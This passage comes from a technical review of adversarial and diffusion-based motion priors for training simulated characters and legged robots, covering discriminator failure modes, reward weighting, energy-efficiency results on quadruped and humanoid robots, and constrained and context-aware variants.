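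This is a success if the designer chose walking clips to rule out running, but if those were simply the clips available, the prior imposed a constraint that nobody intended. The discriminator receives the same data in both cases, so it can't distinguish a movement that the performers avoided from one that nobody happened to record.

A single 18-second clip of a zombie walk was enough to make the character shamble convincingly. Its task score of 0.94 is the highest in the table only because the target speed stayed at 1 metre per second. On identical tasks, the zombie did worse than the character trained on ordinary clips, scoring 0.50 against 0.63 at reaching a location and 0.60 against 0.78 at dribbling a ball.

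Peng and colleagues suggest that natural motion implicitly carries properties such as safety and energy efficiency, but recorded motion has these properties only if the performers moved safely and efficiently. A discriminator trained on recordings of people who limp will reward limping, because the method does not rank one style above another.

Choosing the clips is therefore a way of choosing the constraints. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* selects 127 walking clips from a large public archive so that the prior covers only walking.

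### Failures that a single transition cannot reveal

When Peng and colleagues removed the speeds from the discriminator's input, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground held a fixed pose there instead. The discriminator could in principle work out speed from two successive poses, but a body that turns full circle during the two-second clip turns only about 6 degrees between frames, so a frozen pose differs little from a recorded pair. Expressed as a speed, the same difference is about 3 radians per second against zero, which is much easier to detect. The gradient penalty probably made the frozen pose harder to catch, since it keeps the discriminator's output flat near recorded transitions. The rule that ends a run when the body touches the ground couldn't stop this behavior either, because Peng and colleagues had switched it off to allow rolling.

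The front flip failed even with the full input. The character shuffled forwards and never flipped, much as one of the *DeepMimic* characters replaced a backflip with a small hop. No single transition shows that a flip is missing. Suppose the moments before and after the flip make up a quarter of the clip, and the character repeats only those. Each of its transitions is then four times as likely under the policy as in the data, so an ideal discriminator would still give it a reward of 0.36 per step while it stayed on its feet. An attempted flip that ends in a fall earns nothing more after the fall. A tracking policy can avoid this problem by ending any run in which the pose strays too far from the clip, but AMP has no target pose to compare against.

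*ADP* gives its discriminator longer windows of movement instead of single transitions. This should make a frozen pose or an endless shuffle easier to detect, but it should also make new sequences harder to assemble, since a longer window is more likely to span the join between two clips.

### Mode collapse

With a large and varied dataset, AMP policies tend to imitate only a small part of it, even when other motions in the dataset would suit the task better. Peng and colleagues call this mode collapse, the usual name for the same fault in image generators.

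This can happen even though the formula for the ideal reward suggests it shouldn't. A character that perfectly copies one tenth of the recordings performs those movements ten times as often as they appear in the full set, so it would earn only 0.17 per step, while the movements it ignores would earn nearly 1. But the character can earn that higher reward only by trying those movements. The discriminator also scores each transition separately, so its scores don't indicate which kinds of movement are missing.

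A task can also require the character to use only part of the data. Suppose half the recordings show walking and half show running, and the command is always to move at 1 metre per second. A character that walks exactly like the performers now walks twice as often as they did, so its ideal style reward is 0.56 instead of 0.75. Breaking into a run would raise the style reward to nearly 1, a gain of 0.22 after weighting, but running at 4.5 metres per second would reduce the weighted task reward by 0.48. The character therefore keeps walking and receives a lower style reward, even though its walk is faultless. The style reward depends on how well the character's mix of movements matches the dataset, as well as on how natural each movement is.

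Some recent work deals with this by giving the discriminator the context that AMP left out. *T-GMP* (2026) reports that distinct styles can merge under standard AMP when several suit the same task, and supplies a map of the terrain so that the recorded movement to be matched depends on the ground. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) trains one discriminator on getting up after a fall and another on walking and running. It gives the second the commanded speed, so a slow walk needs to match only the slow recordings. However, somebody must now sort or label the clips, which AMP had made unnecessary.

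AMP's discriminator also depends on the policy it was trained with. *FMP* (2026) lists this as a drawback of adversarial priors in general, because each new policy needs a new discriminator and the whole dataset. Like some other recent methods, *FMP* uses a frozen generative model instead.

### When the discriminator finds the wrong difference

A discriminator uses any difference that separates the recorded movement from the robot's, whether or not people would care about it. Retargeted clips often contain sliding feet or limbs that sink into the floor, which a simulated robot can't reproduce. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that the discriminator can learn to recognise recordings by these faults. The discriminator then gives the robot low scores however well the robot moves, so the style reward stops being informative.

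They tested this on 12 clips by replacing the retargeted motion with the motion a simulated robot produced while tracking it. On 10 of the clips, this made the two sets harder for the discriminator to separate, but the robot copied the motion more accurately on only 6 of the 12. The largest gains came on cartwheels and kicks. For running and walking on the two humanoid bodies, the ordinary AMP policies were at least as accurate. Faulty recordings therefore matter most for movements near the limits of what the robot can do.

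When the task reward is sparse, the policy can behave oddly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to get up from lying face down, using one clip and a reward only for an upright trunk and stable standing. The AMP policy got stuck with its body bent and propped on its head. They suspect that either the clip was faulty or the policy exploited the task reward. Both could contribute, because when the style reward is low for every movement, only the task reward can favour one movement over another. The test favoured their own method, as they deliberately kept the task rewards minimal, and AMP learned ordinary walking under a fuller reward. Even then, its walking was less efficient. At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second in simulation, its cost of transport was about twice that of the policy trained with their method on the same task reward.

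## Hand-written penalties against recorded motion on real robots

AMP was designed for animated characters, which have no motors to damage. Engineers training real robots usually watched for faults in the gait, added a penalty for each one and trained again. Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a few seconds of recorded dog movement could replace these penalties.

### One penalty for each fault

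Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) give a typical list of hand-written penalties in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained thousands of simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal at once, which cut training on rough ground to under 20 minutes. Their reward had nine terms. Two were for following the commanded speed and turning rate, six were penalties, and one rewarded longer steps, which made the gait look better.

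None of these terms specifies a gait. The robot always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the terms' weights. The same reward worked for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. For Unitree's A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they had to reduce the torque penalty and change the default joint angles. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk only with an extra reward for standing on one foot.

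Escontrela and colleagues used a longer version of this list for comparison. It keeps some form of all seven terms and adds six more, for tilt, falls, hard landings, and joint and motor limits.

| Term | Weight | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed of the body | −2 | bouncing |
| Roll and pitch speed | −0.05 | rocking |
| Tilt of the body | −0.01 | leaning |
| Joint torque | −0.00001 | using more force than necessary |
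| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | jerky legs |
| Change in action between steps | −0.01 | trembling |
| Contact by any part except the feet | −1 | walking on knees or shins |
| Early end of a run | −0.5 | falling |
| Joint below its lower limit | −10 | bending a joint too far one way |
| Joint above its upper limit | −10 | bending a joint too far the other way |
| Torque beyond the motor's limit | −0.0002 | demanding more than the motor can deliver |
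| Time each foot spends in the air | +1 | short, rapid steps |
| Large contact forces | −1 | stamping |

The largest weight is 40 million times the smallest, partly because the quantities have different units, and someone has to choose every weight. It is also easy to make mistakes. Four of the formulas in the paper swap "max" and "min", and the last, as written, penalises soft landings and ignores hard ones. This is presumably a slip in the write-up and not in the code. The list has no energy term, although Fu and colleagues had found that when a robot saves energy, several of the quantities engineers penalise fall without separate penalties.

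### Four and a half seconds of a German Shepherd

Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated A1 to follow speed commands with three rewards: the task reward alone, one that included the 13 hand-written terms, and the task reward plus an AMP style reward. The recordings for AMP totaled 4.5 seconds and showed a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35. Training took 16 hours on one graphics card and covered about 4.2 years of simulated movement, with random changes in friction, weight and motor response to prepare the policy for a real robot.

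They then measured average speed and cost of transport in simulation, counting only the positive power of each motor.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed, task reward alone | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Actual speed, 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Actual speed, AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, task reward alone | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
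| Cost of transport, 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The robot trained on the task reward alone vibrated its legs. Multiplying its cost of transport by its weight and speed gives the power it used. For a 12-kilogram robot, that is about 690 watts at the lowest speed and 980 at the highest, compared with 45 and 200 for the AMP robot. The vibrating robot needed only about 40% more power to go four times as fast, so most of its power evidently went into vibration rather than travel.

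Escontrela and colleagues attribute this gait to inaccuracies in the simulator. The robot pushes itself along with many hard impacts, which simulators model imperfectly. A real A1's motors could not produce the required speeds and torques, and the impacts might damage the robot, so the researchers never ran this policy on hardware.

The AMP policy ran on a real A1 without further training. It paced at 1 metre per second, switched to a canter when the commanded speed rose to 2 metres per second, and followed a course with sharp turns. It also followed commands for speeds and turning rates that the dog clips did not contain. But the hardware results are mostly qualitative, and the efficiency figures in the table all come from simulation.

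The AMP robot was 4% to 10% slower than commanded at every speed. This is unsurprising given the reward weights. At a command of 1.6 metres per second, the shortfall of 0.08 metres per second lowers the reward by at most about 0.03 per step (if the speed term has a weight of no more than 1), and a rise of about 0.04 in the style score would offset that. The robot trained with hand-written terms was too fast at every speed, and its average error was just as large, at 0.06 metres per second.

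The 13 terms also achieved 92% to 96% of AMP's reduction in cost of transport. AMP's cost of transport was still 21% to 32% lower than with the hand-written terms, and no one had to write or weight 13 terms to get it. Escontrela and colleagues don't describe how they tuned the list for the A1, so better weights might remove some of the difference in cost of transport.

An energy penalty would have been a more demanding comparison. Fu and colleagues used the same model of robot, and if their energy figures are in joules per metre, dividing them by the robot's weight gives costs of transport of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.77. These are all lower than AMP's, but Fu and colleagues subtracted the energy of braking, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The project page of Escontrela and colleagues shows an informal race between the two robots but gives no energy measurements.

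### Whether a dog's efficiency carries over

Escontrela and colleagues suggest that evolution made dogs efficient and that the policy picked up some of this efficiency from the recordings. The low cost of transport and the change of gait with speed both fit this explanation. But most of the data also fits a simpler explanation, that a discriminator trained on any smooth motion should learn to reject vibration, whether or not the motion came from an efficient animal.

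Training the robot on smooth motion that no animal performed could separate the two. Escontrela and colleagues mention that clips made by an animator can also train the discriminator, but don't report the cost of transport of a robot trained that way.

They also don't test their claim that the robot picks the most efficient gait at each speed. They describe pacing as optimal at low speeds and cantering as more efficient at high ones, but never make the robot use another gait at the same speed for comparison. The clips also contain no ordinary walk, the gait that Fu and colleagues' robot learned at low speed.

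Schperberg, Menner and Di Cairano (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots*, asked directly whether imitating an animal saves energy in a robot with fewer joints. They also used the A1, which has three motors per leg, and compared three kinds of controller in simulation:

- a planner that leaves each foot on the ground until it is outside an ellipse beneath the hip, then takes a step
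- a policy trained to follow speed commands, with four hand-written terms for joint motion, abrupt actions, time in the air and self-collision
- a policy trained to follow speed commands while tracking recorded dog motion.

At low to medium speeds, the planner's cost of transport was 50.4% lower than that of the policy with hand-written terms. That policy did better than the dog imitator at nearly every speed. Above about 0.6 metres per second, both learned policies used slightly less energy than the planner. Schperberg and colleagues conclude that imitating animals may be less effective for robots with few joints.

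The number of joints can't fully explain the result, because Escontrela and colleagues used the same model of robot and found the opposite. They imitated the dog with a style reward, while Schperberg and colleagues used a tracking reward, which leaves a robot less freedom. In the later study by Schperberg and colleagues, the imitation policy also lacked the four extra terms given to the policy it was compared with, and both policies trained for 150 million steps, compared with 4 billion in the earlier study. It seems safer to conclude only that copying a dog's joint angles closely is a poor way to save energy on an A1.

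The planner's result matters more for the evolutionary explanation because the planner used no animal data. It followed a geometric rule with settings chosen for efficiency, and it used half the energy of a policy trained with hand-written terms. Using less energy than such a policy, as the AMP robot did, is therefore weak evidence that a robot has inherited an animal's efficiency. Schperberg and colleagues also found that at speeds up to 0.4 metres per second, walking with their planner took 59% of the energy of trotting, which suggests that clips without a walk may omit the most useful gait at those speeds.

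### Adding recordings to penalties in a humanoid

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* tests two aids to efficiency, separately and together. One is recorded motion. The other is inspired by passive walkers, simple machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors. Early in training, the simulator tilts gravity by up to 5 degrees, so that walking forward on flat ground resembles walking downhill. Extra reward terms, including a penalty on positive work, apply during the same period. The tilt and the extra terms fade out a little over halfway through training, and the robot then has to walk under normal gravity.

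The experimenters trained a 29-joint Unitree G1 with neither aid, with each aid alone, and with both. AMP stayed on throughout, with a weight of only 0.1. All four versions also kept the same 12 hand-written terms, so the recordings here supplement the penalties instead of replacing them.

Policies with AMP walked more slowly, averaging 0.86 to 1.00 metres per second versus about 1.23 without it, so the experimenters compared costs at matched speeds. The figures are averages over three training runs for forward walking in simulation.

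| Training | Cost of transport | Reduction | Speed error (m/s) | Failed to make progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.564 | – | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Guidance | 0.543 | 3.75% | 0.118 | 0.07% |
| AMP | 0.498 | 11.67% | 0.256 | 15.95% |
| Both | 0.459 | 18.66% | 0.244 | 4.60% |

The recordings saved about three times as much energy as the guidance, and the two together saved slightly more than the sum of their separate savings. With three runs per version, that slight excess could be chance.

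As with the A1, the prior made the robot follow commands less closely. The speed error more than doubled, mainly because the robot accelerated more gradually, and the robot with AMP alone got stuck in about one test in six. The cost of transport excludes tests in which the robot covered less than half a metre, which slightly favours the AMP-only version. AMP was also harder to train. With a policy network that has no memory, the AMP version got stuck in more than 85% of tests, while the versions without AMP still worked.

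On a real G1 walking forward, the cost of transport was 0.581 with neither guidance nor AMP, 0.555 with guidance alone, 0.521 with AMP alone and 0.436 with both. AMP alone reduced it by 10%, and the two together reduced it by 25%. These figures come from one policy per version and only a few walks in each direction, but they are better evidence than the A1 study provides that recorded motion can save energy outside a simulator.

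A person gets 40–50% of the positive power in each stride from the ankles, about the same from the hips, and only 14–17% from the knees. The robot without recordings or guidance got 5% from its ankles, 31% from its knees and 64% from its hips. Adding AMP cut the knees' share to 17%, about the same as a person's, and raised the ankles' share to 11%, which was still far too low. The hips' share rose to 72%, even further above a person's.

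AMP also gave the robot a more upright posture, a more natural arm swing and strides that lasted 0.47 seconds instead of 0.31. The paper concludes that recordings transfer a person's movements but not the way the body supplies the energy for them. Part of the difference comes from the measurements, because the human figures include energy that tendons store and return, and the robot has no tendons.

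This limits the evolutionary explanation. Evolution shaped an animal's muscles and tendons as well as its movements, and the recordings contain only the movements. A robot can still save energy by copying the parts of the movements that suit its own body, such as a slower stride, but the recordings don't indicate which parts those are.

### Penalties that remain beside the style reward

The humanoid systems of 2026 usually combine the style reward with hand-written terms, which it was meant to replace in 2022. *ADP* reports that Wu and colleagues had earlier combined AMP with penalties to get a four-legged robot across varied terrain.

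*DAMP* trains a 1.2-metre humanoid, the Noetix N2, to cross stairs, slopes and rubble without cameras or other sensors that detect the terrain. Its table of rewards has two terms for following commands and 12 others, only one fewer than the list that Escontrela and colleagues set out to replace. Seven of the 12 have counterparts in that list:

- tilt
- contact forces
- time in the air
- joint acceleration
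- abrupt actions
- collisions
- joint limits.

The other five cover sliding feet, energy, joint speed limits, and departures from a default pose (one term for the whole body and one for the upper body). The text also describes a reward for keeping exactly one foot on the ground, except for brief moments when both are down. A separate penalty applies to policies whose actions change sharply in response to small changes in what the robot senses.

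The recordings are necessary even with all these terms. When the experimenters removed the style reward, the robot moved its left and right sides differently, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together on difficult ground. The average difficulty it reached in simulation fell from 5.76 to 4.74 on stairs and from 5.89 to 4.32 on rough ground. The penalties had presumably been tuned with the style reward in place, so they might have done better if tuned to work alone. But tuning was harder without the recordings, because the effects of the different terms were more difficult to separate.

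*T-GMP* reports the same benefit. Its reward includes smoothness and energy penalties, but their exact weights matter less with the style reward in place, and the experimenters could reuse one set of weights with only small changes. In both systems, the recordings made the penalties easier to tune but did not eliminate them.

Other systems keep similar terms. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* includes terms for smoothness, posture, energy and falls. *TAGA* (2026), which trains a humanoid to look at the terrain ahead, adds AMP to hand-written terms for posture, joints, foot contacts and safety.

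Some of these penalties cover things that a discriminator can't detect. AMP's discriminator receives no motor torques or landing forces, so it can penalise a hard landing only if the movement also looks different. Escontrela and colleagues' robot worked without such terms, perhaps because dog-like movement on flat ground seldom involves large forces. A humanoid on stairs has less margin for error. To make up for the missing force information, *ADP* trains its discriminator on features of the robot's dynamics instead of its pose and movement.

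That explanation doesn't account for the penalties on tilt and posture, though. Recorded motion clearly shows both, yet *DAMP* and the study of passive-walking guidance still use hand-written penalties for them.

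## Deciding which recorded behaviour counts and how much

A prior learned from all the available recordings and applied at every moment will sometimes conflict with the task. If the recordings show people walking on flat ground, the prior rewards a robot for keeping its feet low, even on stairs, where it needs to lift them higher. A movement can also be natural but wrong for the situation. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* gives the example of a character that has to reach a target. It should walk if the target is near, run if it is far away, and turn round first if it is behind. A standard style reward compares all three movements with the same recordings wherever the target is, so it doesn't help the character choose between them.

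### Fixed weights

The simplest remedy is to give the prior less weight. Most of the systems described so far add the task and style rewards with fixed weights, and the published weights vary widely. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights separately for each gait of a 12-joint humanoid and multiplies the style reward by a further factor, 0.3 for walking and 0.6 for goose-stepping. The last column below shows how much style reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, a policy would give up to gain 0.1 in task reward.

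| System | Task weight | Style weight | Style worth 0.1 of task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AMP characters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| A1 robot with dog clips | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| G1 robot with passive-walking guidance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 12-joint humanoid, goose-stepping | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 12-joint humanoid, walking | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.3 | 1.33 |

The rows are hard to compare because the task reward is scaled differently in each. The task reward of the original AMP characters was at most 1. The walking reward of Wu and colleagues includes, among other terms, one for forward speed with a weight of 5. If that term peaks at 1, it contributes at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 per step, while style contributes at most 0.06. But much of the training code for legged robots multiplies each task term by the length of a time step, here 0.02 seconds, which would reduce the 4 to 0.08. A published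 split of 0.8 to 0.2 could therefore describe a prior that hardly matters or one that matters almost as much as speed.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, even when both rewards range from 0 to 1, because training responds to differences in reward between the behaviours a policy tries. If every gait it tries has a style reward between 0.70 and 0.75 and a task reward between 0.2 and 0.9, the task reward almost entirely determines which gaits training favours. Influence also depends on when the policy receives each reward. In *FMP*, a humanoid learns tennis with a hitting reward that is above zero only within about a tenth of a second of contact, whereas the style reward arrives fifty times a second.

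To correct for this, *FMP* computes a separate advantage for each reward. An advantage is how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. The method rescales the task and style advantages to the same spread before weighting them, so that each weight more closely reflects its reward's influence.

For simpler tasks, *FMP* multiplies the rewards instead. Leaving out a term for smooth actions, the reward is

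task × (f + (1 − f) × style),

where f is a minimum share of the task reward that the robot keeps however badly it moves. With f at 0.3, a robot that does the task perfectly in an unnatural way earns 0.3, and one that stands naturally without doing the task earns nothing. Under a weighted sum, standing naturally would still earn the style reward.

Wu and colleagues turned the prior off for running and jumping. They had few suitable recordings, and they argue that the discriminator would penalise the large, fast movements these gaits need. They report better results on all five gaits than with AMP applied uniformly. Walking uses the prior in both cases, so its improvement must come from something else, such as the weights for each gait. The case against a prior for running also depends more on the recordings than on the gait, since the original AMP characters ran well when their clips included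 running.

### The cost of a misaligned prior

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Centric Policy Optimization from Misaligned Motion Priors* that no fixed weight is right when the recordings are misaligned with the task, that is, when every policy that is best for the task moves differently from the recordings. They state a theorem that the policy with the highest weighted sum is then never among the best for the task.

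As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose a robot can only walk, with a task reward of 1 and a style reward of 0.5, or crawl, with a task reward of 0 and a style reward of 0.6. Crawling matches the recordings better, but with weights of 0.5 each, walking scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.3. The published proof works only if the gain in style reward outweighs the loss in task reward.

A weaker version holds when a policy can change gradually. Let x be how far the movement departs from the best one for the task, in the direction of the recordings. Close to the best movement, the loss in task reward is about kx²/2 and the gain in style is about sx, for some positive constants k and s. With weights w on the task and 1 − w on style, the sum is highest at

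x = (1 − w)s / (wk).

This is above zero for any w below 1, so the policy always loses some task performance. But the loss shrinks with the square of (1 − w)/w. Going from equal weights to 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style divides that ratio by 9, which cuts the style gain by a factor of 9 and the task loss by a factor of 81. A small weight on a slightly misaligned prior therefore reduces task performance very little.

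### A minimum level of task performance

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, replaced the fixed weight with a constraint. Their method, ConsMimic, makes the style return as high as possible while keeping

V ≥ αV\*,

where V is the policy's average task return, V\* is the best average it has reached so far, and α is a fraction that the designer chooses. A designer who sets α to 0.9 is willing to lose 10% of task performance for the sake of style, which is easier to judge than a style weight of 0.65.

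Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so training starts with the task reward alone and uses the result as the first V\*. If the policy later does better, V\* rises, and it never falls. The policy has therefore already reached any level the constraint requires, although one overestimate of V\* would make the constraint too strict for the rest of training.

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the constraint by acting as a price on falling short. It changes by

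λ ← λ − η(V − αV\*),

where η is a step size. ConsMimic converts λ into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^−λ), and applies that weight to the task advantage and the remainder to the style advantage.

Suppose V\* is 100, α is 0.9 and λ is 0, so task and style each have a weight of 0.5. The policy's task return is 84, which is 6 below the required 90. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises to 0.6 and the task weight to 0.65. Now take an action with a task advantage of −1 and a style advantage of 1.2, such as approaching a step and lifting a foot only as high as in the recordings. Before the update, its combined advantage is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.10, so training makes the action more likely. After the update, its combined advantage is −0.22, so training makes it less likely. If the task return then recovers to 95, λ falls to 0.1 and the task weight to 0.52.

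Schumacher and colleagues used much the same idea when they raised the effort weight only while their model could still walk. ConsMimic favours the task more than its constraint requires, because λ can't go below zero and so the task always keeps at least half the weight. An exact solution would give the task no weight whenever performance was above the required level. Wen and colleagues accept this difference because it makes training more stable.

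The experiments compared ConsMimic with fixed style weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and with no style reward, on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The recordings were deliberately a poor match for the tasks. The humanoid, for example, had to cross stairs and stepping stones with reference motion from flat ground. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the humanoid imitated the recordings best but failed on both terrains. ConsMimic kept the task reward close to that of training without a style reward, and imitated the recordings better than any other version that could do the tasks.

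The arm shows the effect of α most clearly. Its task was to reach a point efficiently, but the demonstrations followed a wavy path. With α at 1.0 the demonstrations had no effect on the arm's path, at 0.9 the path was partly wavy, and at 0.8 the arm followed the wave fully while still meeting the constraint.

On a real ANYmal robot running back and forth at 2 metres per second, mechanical work fell by 14.5%, from 1,337 joules with a policy trained on the task alone to 1,143 joules. This is weak evidence of a saving, because the robot completed only eight rounds and the figures varied by about 500 joules either way. The time each foot spent in the air rose more clearly, from 0.28 to 0.37 seconds.

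Poorly matched recordings also worsened mode collapse, in which the humanoid repeated one part of the walking cycle instead of the whole cycle. The constraint controlled how much the recordings counted but did not prevent this, so Wen and colleagues used symmetry as a second prior. They added mirror images of both the recordings and the robot's movements to the discriminator's training, and averaged the style reward over each movement and its mirror image. On stairs, this raised a symmetry score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.74 to 0.81.

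ConsMimic has only one weight for the whole policy at any time. On a course that is half flat ground and half stairs, raising the task weight to protect the robot on the stairs also weakens the prior on the flat ground, where the recordings fit. Wen and colleagues also point out that the method can't separate the useful features of a recording from the harmful ones.

### Conflicts within a single update

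Zheng and colleagues' method, Task-Centric Motion Priors, applies a similar constraint to every update of the policy. Each reward has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that reward fastest. The method looks for the update that raises the style reward most without lowering the task reward. This update is the style gradient with any part that opposes the task gradient removed.

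Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, with a task gradient of (1, 0) and a style gradient of (−2, 2). Averaging the gradients gives (−0.5, 1), which lowers the task reward. Removing the part of the style gradient that opposes the task gradient gives (0, 2), which raises the style reward without changing the task reward.

The published formulas don't quite do this. The one in the main text gives (0.31, 0.46), which raises both rewards but doesn't solve the stated problem. The one in the appendix gives (−1.31, 1.54), which lowers the task reward. The constraint is also weaker than the method's name suggests, since it prevents harm to the task but doesn't require progress. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the best permitted update is no update, even if the task reward could still rise. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

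Those experiments used a simulated Unitree G1 and eight combinations of task and recordings. The figures below are task returns, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task and recordings | Task reward only | AMP, medium weight | AMP, full weight | Task-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a speed, natural walking | 293 | 218 | 122 | 320 |
| Matching a speed, walking on the knees | 282 | 268 | 91 | 320 |
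| Navigation | 8.7 | 5.7 | −54 | 11.8 |
| Punching a target | 23.1 | 10.8 | −62 | 20.9 |

The new method's return was close to or above the task-only return, and its style scores were at most 14% below those of AMP with a medium weight. Style scores are only roughly comparable, because they come from discriminators trained alongside the policies. But AMP lost a quarter of the return even with well-matched clips of natural walking, so misalignment can't fully explain that loss. A smaller style weight might have avoided much of it.

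A method can also choose between whole priors. *APC-RL* (Rietz, 2026) describes one that estimates how well each of several priors applies to the task. It uses the priors to guide exploration, refines the useful ones and bypasses those that don't fit, so that poor demonstrations don't limit performance.

### A prior trained in advance

To avoid training a new discriminator for every policy, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, replaced it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They add random noise to recorded clips of ten frames and train the network to guess the noise. A clip x with noise ε becomes

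√a × x + √(1 − a) × ε,

where a is near 1 for light noise and near 0 for heavy noise. They then freeze the network and use it to score the character. At each step, they add noise to the character's last ten frames and ask the network to guess it. The style reward is exp(−w × squared error), where w sets how quickly the reward falls as the guess gets worse.

The guess is worse for unnatural movement because the network treats anything unlike the recordings as noise. Suppose the recordings always show a knee at the same angle m. The best guess is then whatever noise would turn m into the noisy value. If the character's knee is really at x, this guess is wrong by √(a/(1 − a)) × (x − m), and the squared error is

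a/(1 − a) × (x − m)².

This is a tracking penalty, equal to 9 times the squared distance from m under light noise (a = 0.9) and one ninth of that squared distance under heavy noise (a = 0.1). With varied recordings there is no single m, and the target in effect comes from the movements that could have produced the noisy clip. Under heavy noise there are many such movements, and the reward pulls the character towards an average of them. Light noise preserves the details, but the network's predictions are unreliable when the character moves unlike any recording.

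Mu and colleagues therefore average the error over three fixed noise levels. When they picked one level at random at each step, the reward was so erratic that a character meant to learn a backflip tended to stand still or fall backwards.

The main advantage is that one model can be used to train many policies. Mu and colleagues trained a single model on 20 hours of movement in 100 styles, then used it to train policies that walked to a target in a chosen style. Across 12 styles, a separate classifier recognised the intended style 96% of the time. AMP did equally well but needed a discriminator for each style. When the researchers froze an AMP discriminator and used it to train a new policy, recognition fell to 21%. A discriminator learns only to separate the recordings from the movements of the policy it trained with, so a new policy can find unnatural movements that the discriminator never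 learned to reject.

The frozen model also interfered less with the task. In the table, 1 is the highest possible task return. The first three tasks used clips of running, and the last used only three seconds of walking, jogging and running.

| Task | No prior | AMP | Frozen AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
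| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Matching a speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

In the steering task, the character has to face one way while moving another, and AMP did much worse than using no prior. SMP used the same clips without this drop in performance. One likely reason is that AMP penalises even a faultless movement if the character overuses it. SMP's frozen model scores only the movement itself, so it doesn't penalise a character for sidestepping constantly when the task requires it.

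A frozen model has no information about the policy, so nothing in the reward discourages a character from repeating one high-scoring movement. Mu and colleagues report that SMP policies tend to settle on a small set of skills, especially with large datasets.

Training can also be slower with SMP. It took 11.5 hours for one style, compared with 6.2 for AMP, although the SMP model covered 100 styles and AMP's discriminator covered only one.

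The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On six single clips, Mu and colleagues measured the same average error for SMP and AMP, 4.6 centimetres. *FMP* compares whole sets of movements using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the averages and spreads of two sets are. The distance is scaled so that two sets of recordings are 1 apart. For a robot walking to a goal, it was 1.9 with AMP, 5.8 with SMP and 233 without a prior, so SMP removed nearly all of the difference.

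### Relevance learned from success

A frozen model still judges every movement without regard to the situation. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* adds the situation to an existing prior by giving some recordings more weight than others. It keeps an ordinary AMP discriminator and trains a small extra network, called an adapter, to adjust the discriminator's output according to the context, such as the position of a target. While the adapter trains, a recording counts in proportion to

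exp(k × m) / average of exp(k × m) over the recordings,

where m is a score between −1 and 1 for how well the recording matches the context, and k sets how strongly the match counts. Suppose the target is far away, k is 2, and the scores are 0.7 for a running clip, 0.1 for a walking clip and −0.3 for a braking clip. The weights are then 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

Two further networks learn which movements match which contexts from the character's own attempts, without human labels. When the character does better than expected in some context, its movement at that moment counts as a good match. Early in training, walking clips had high weights in every context, presumably because the character was still learning to balance. By the end, long walks had higher weights when the target was near, and fast running had higher weights when it was far away.

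The experimenters applied the method to both AMP and SMP. The figures are average returns over three training runs.

| Task | AMP | AMP with context | SMP | SMP with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a location | 408 | 467 | 376 | 437 |
| Steering | 299 | 480 | 496 | 512 |
| Following a path | 184 | 302 | 252 | 268 |
| Dodging a ball | 424 | 458 | 447 | 471 |
| Dribbling a ball | 319 | 456 | 458 | 466 |

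Context improved every result, by 8% to 64% with AMP and by 2% to 16% with SMP. For steering and dribbling, switching from AMP to plain SMP helped as much as adding context to AMP. Comparisons between AMP and SMP also depend heavily on the clips used, as the dodging scores show. AMP nearly matched SMP here with the varied walking and running clips from the original AMP work, but it failed in the tests by Mu and colleagues, who used only running clips.

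### Whether the task chooses its own prior

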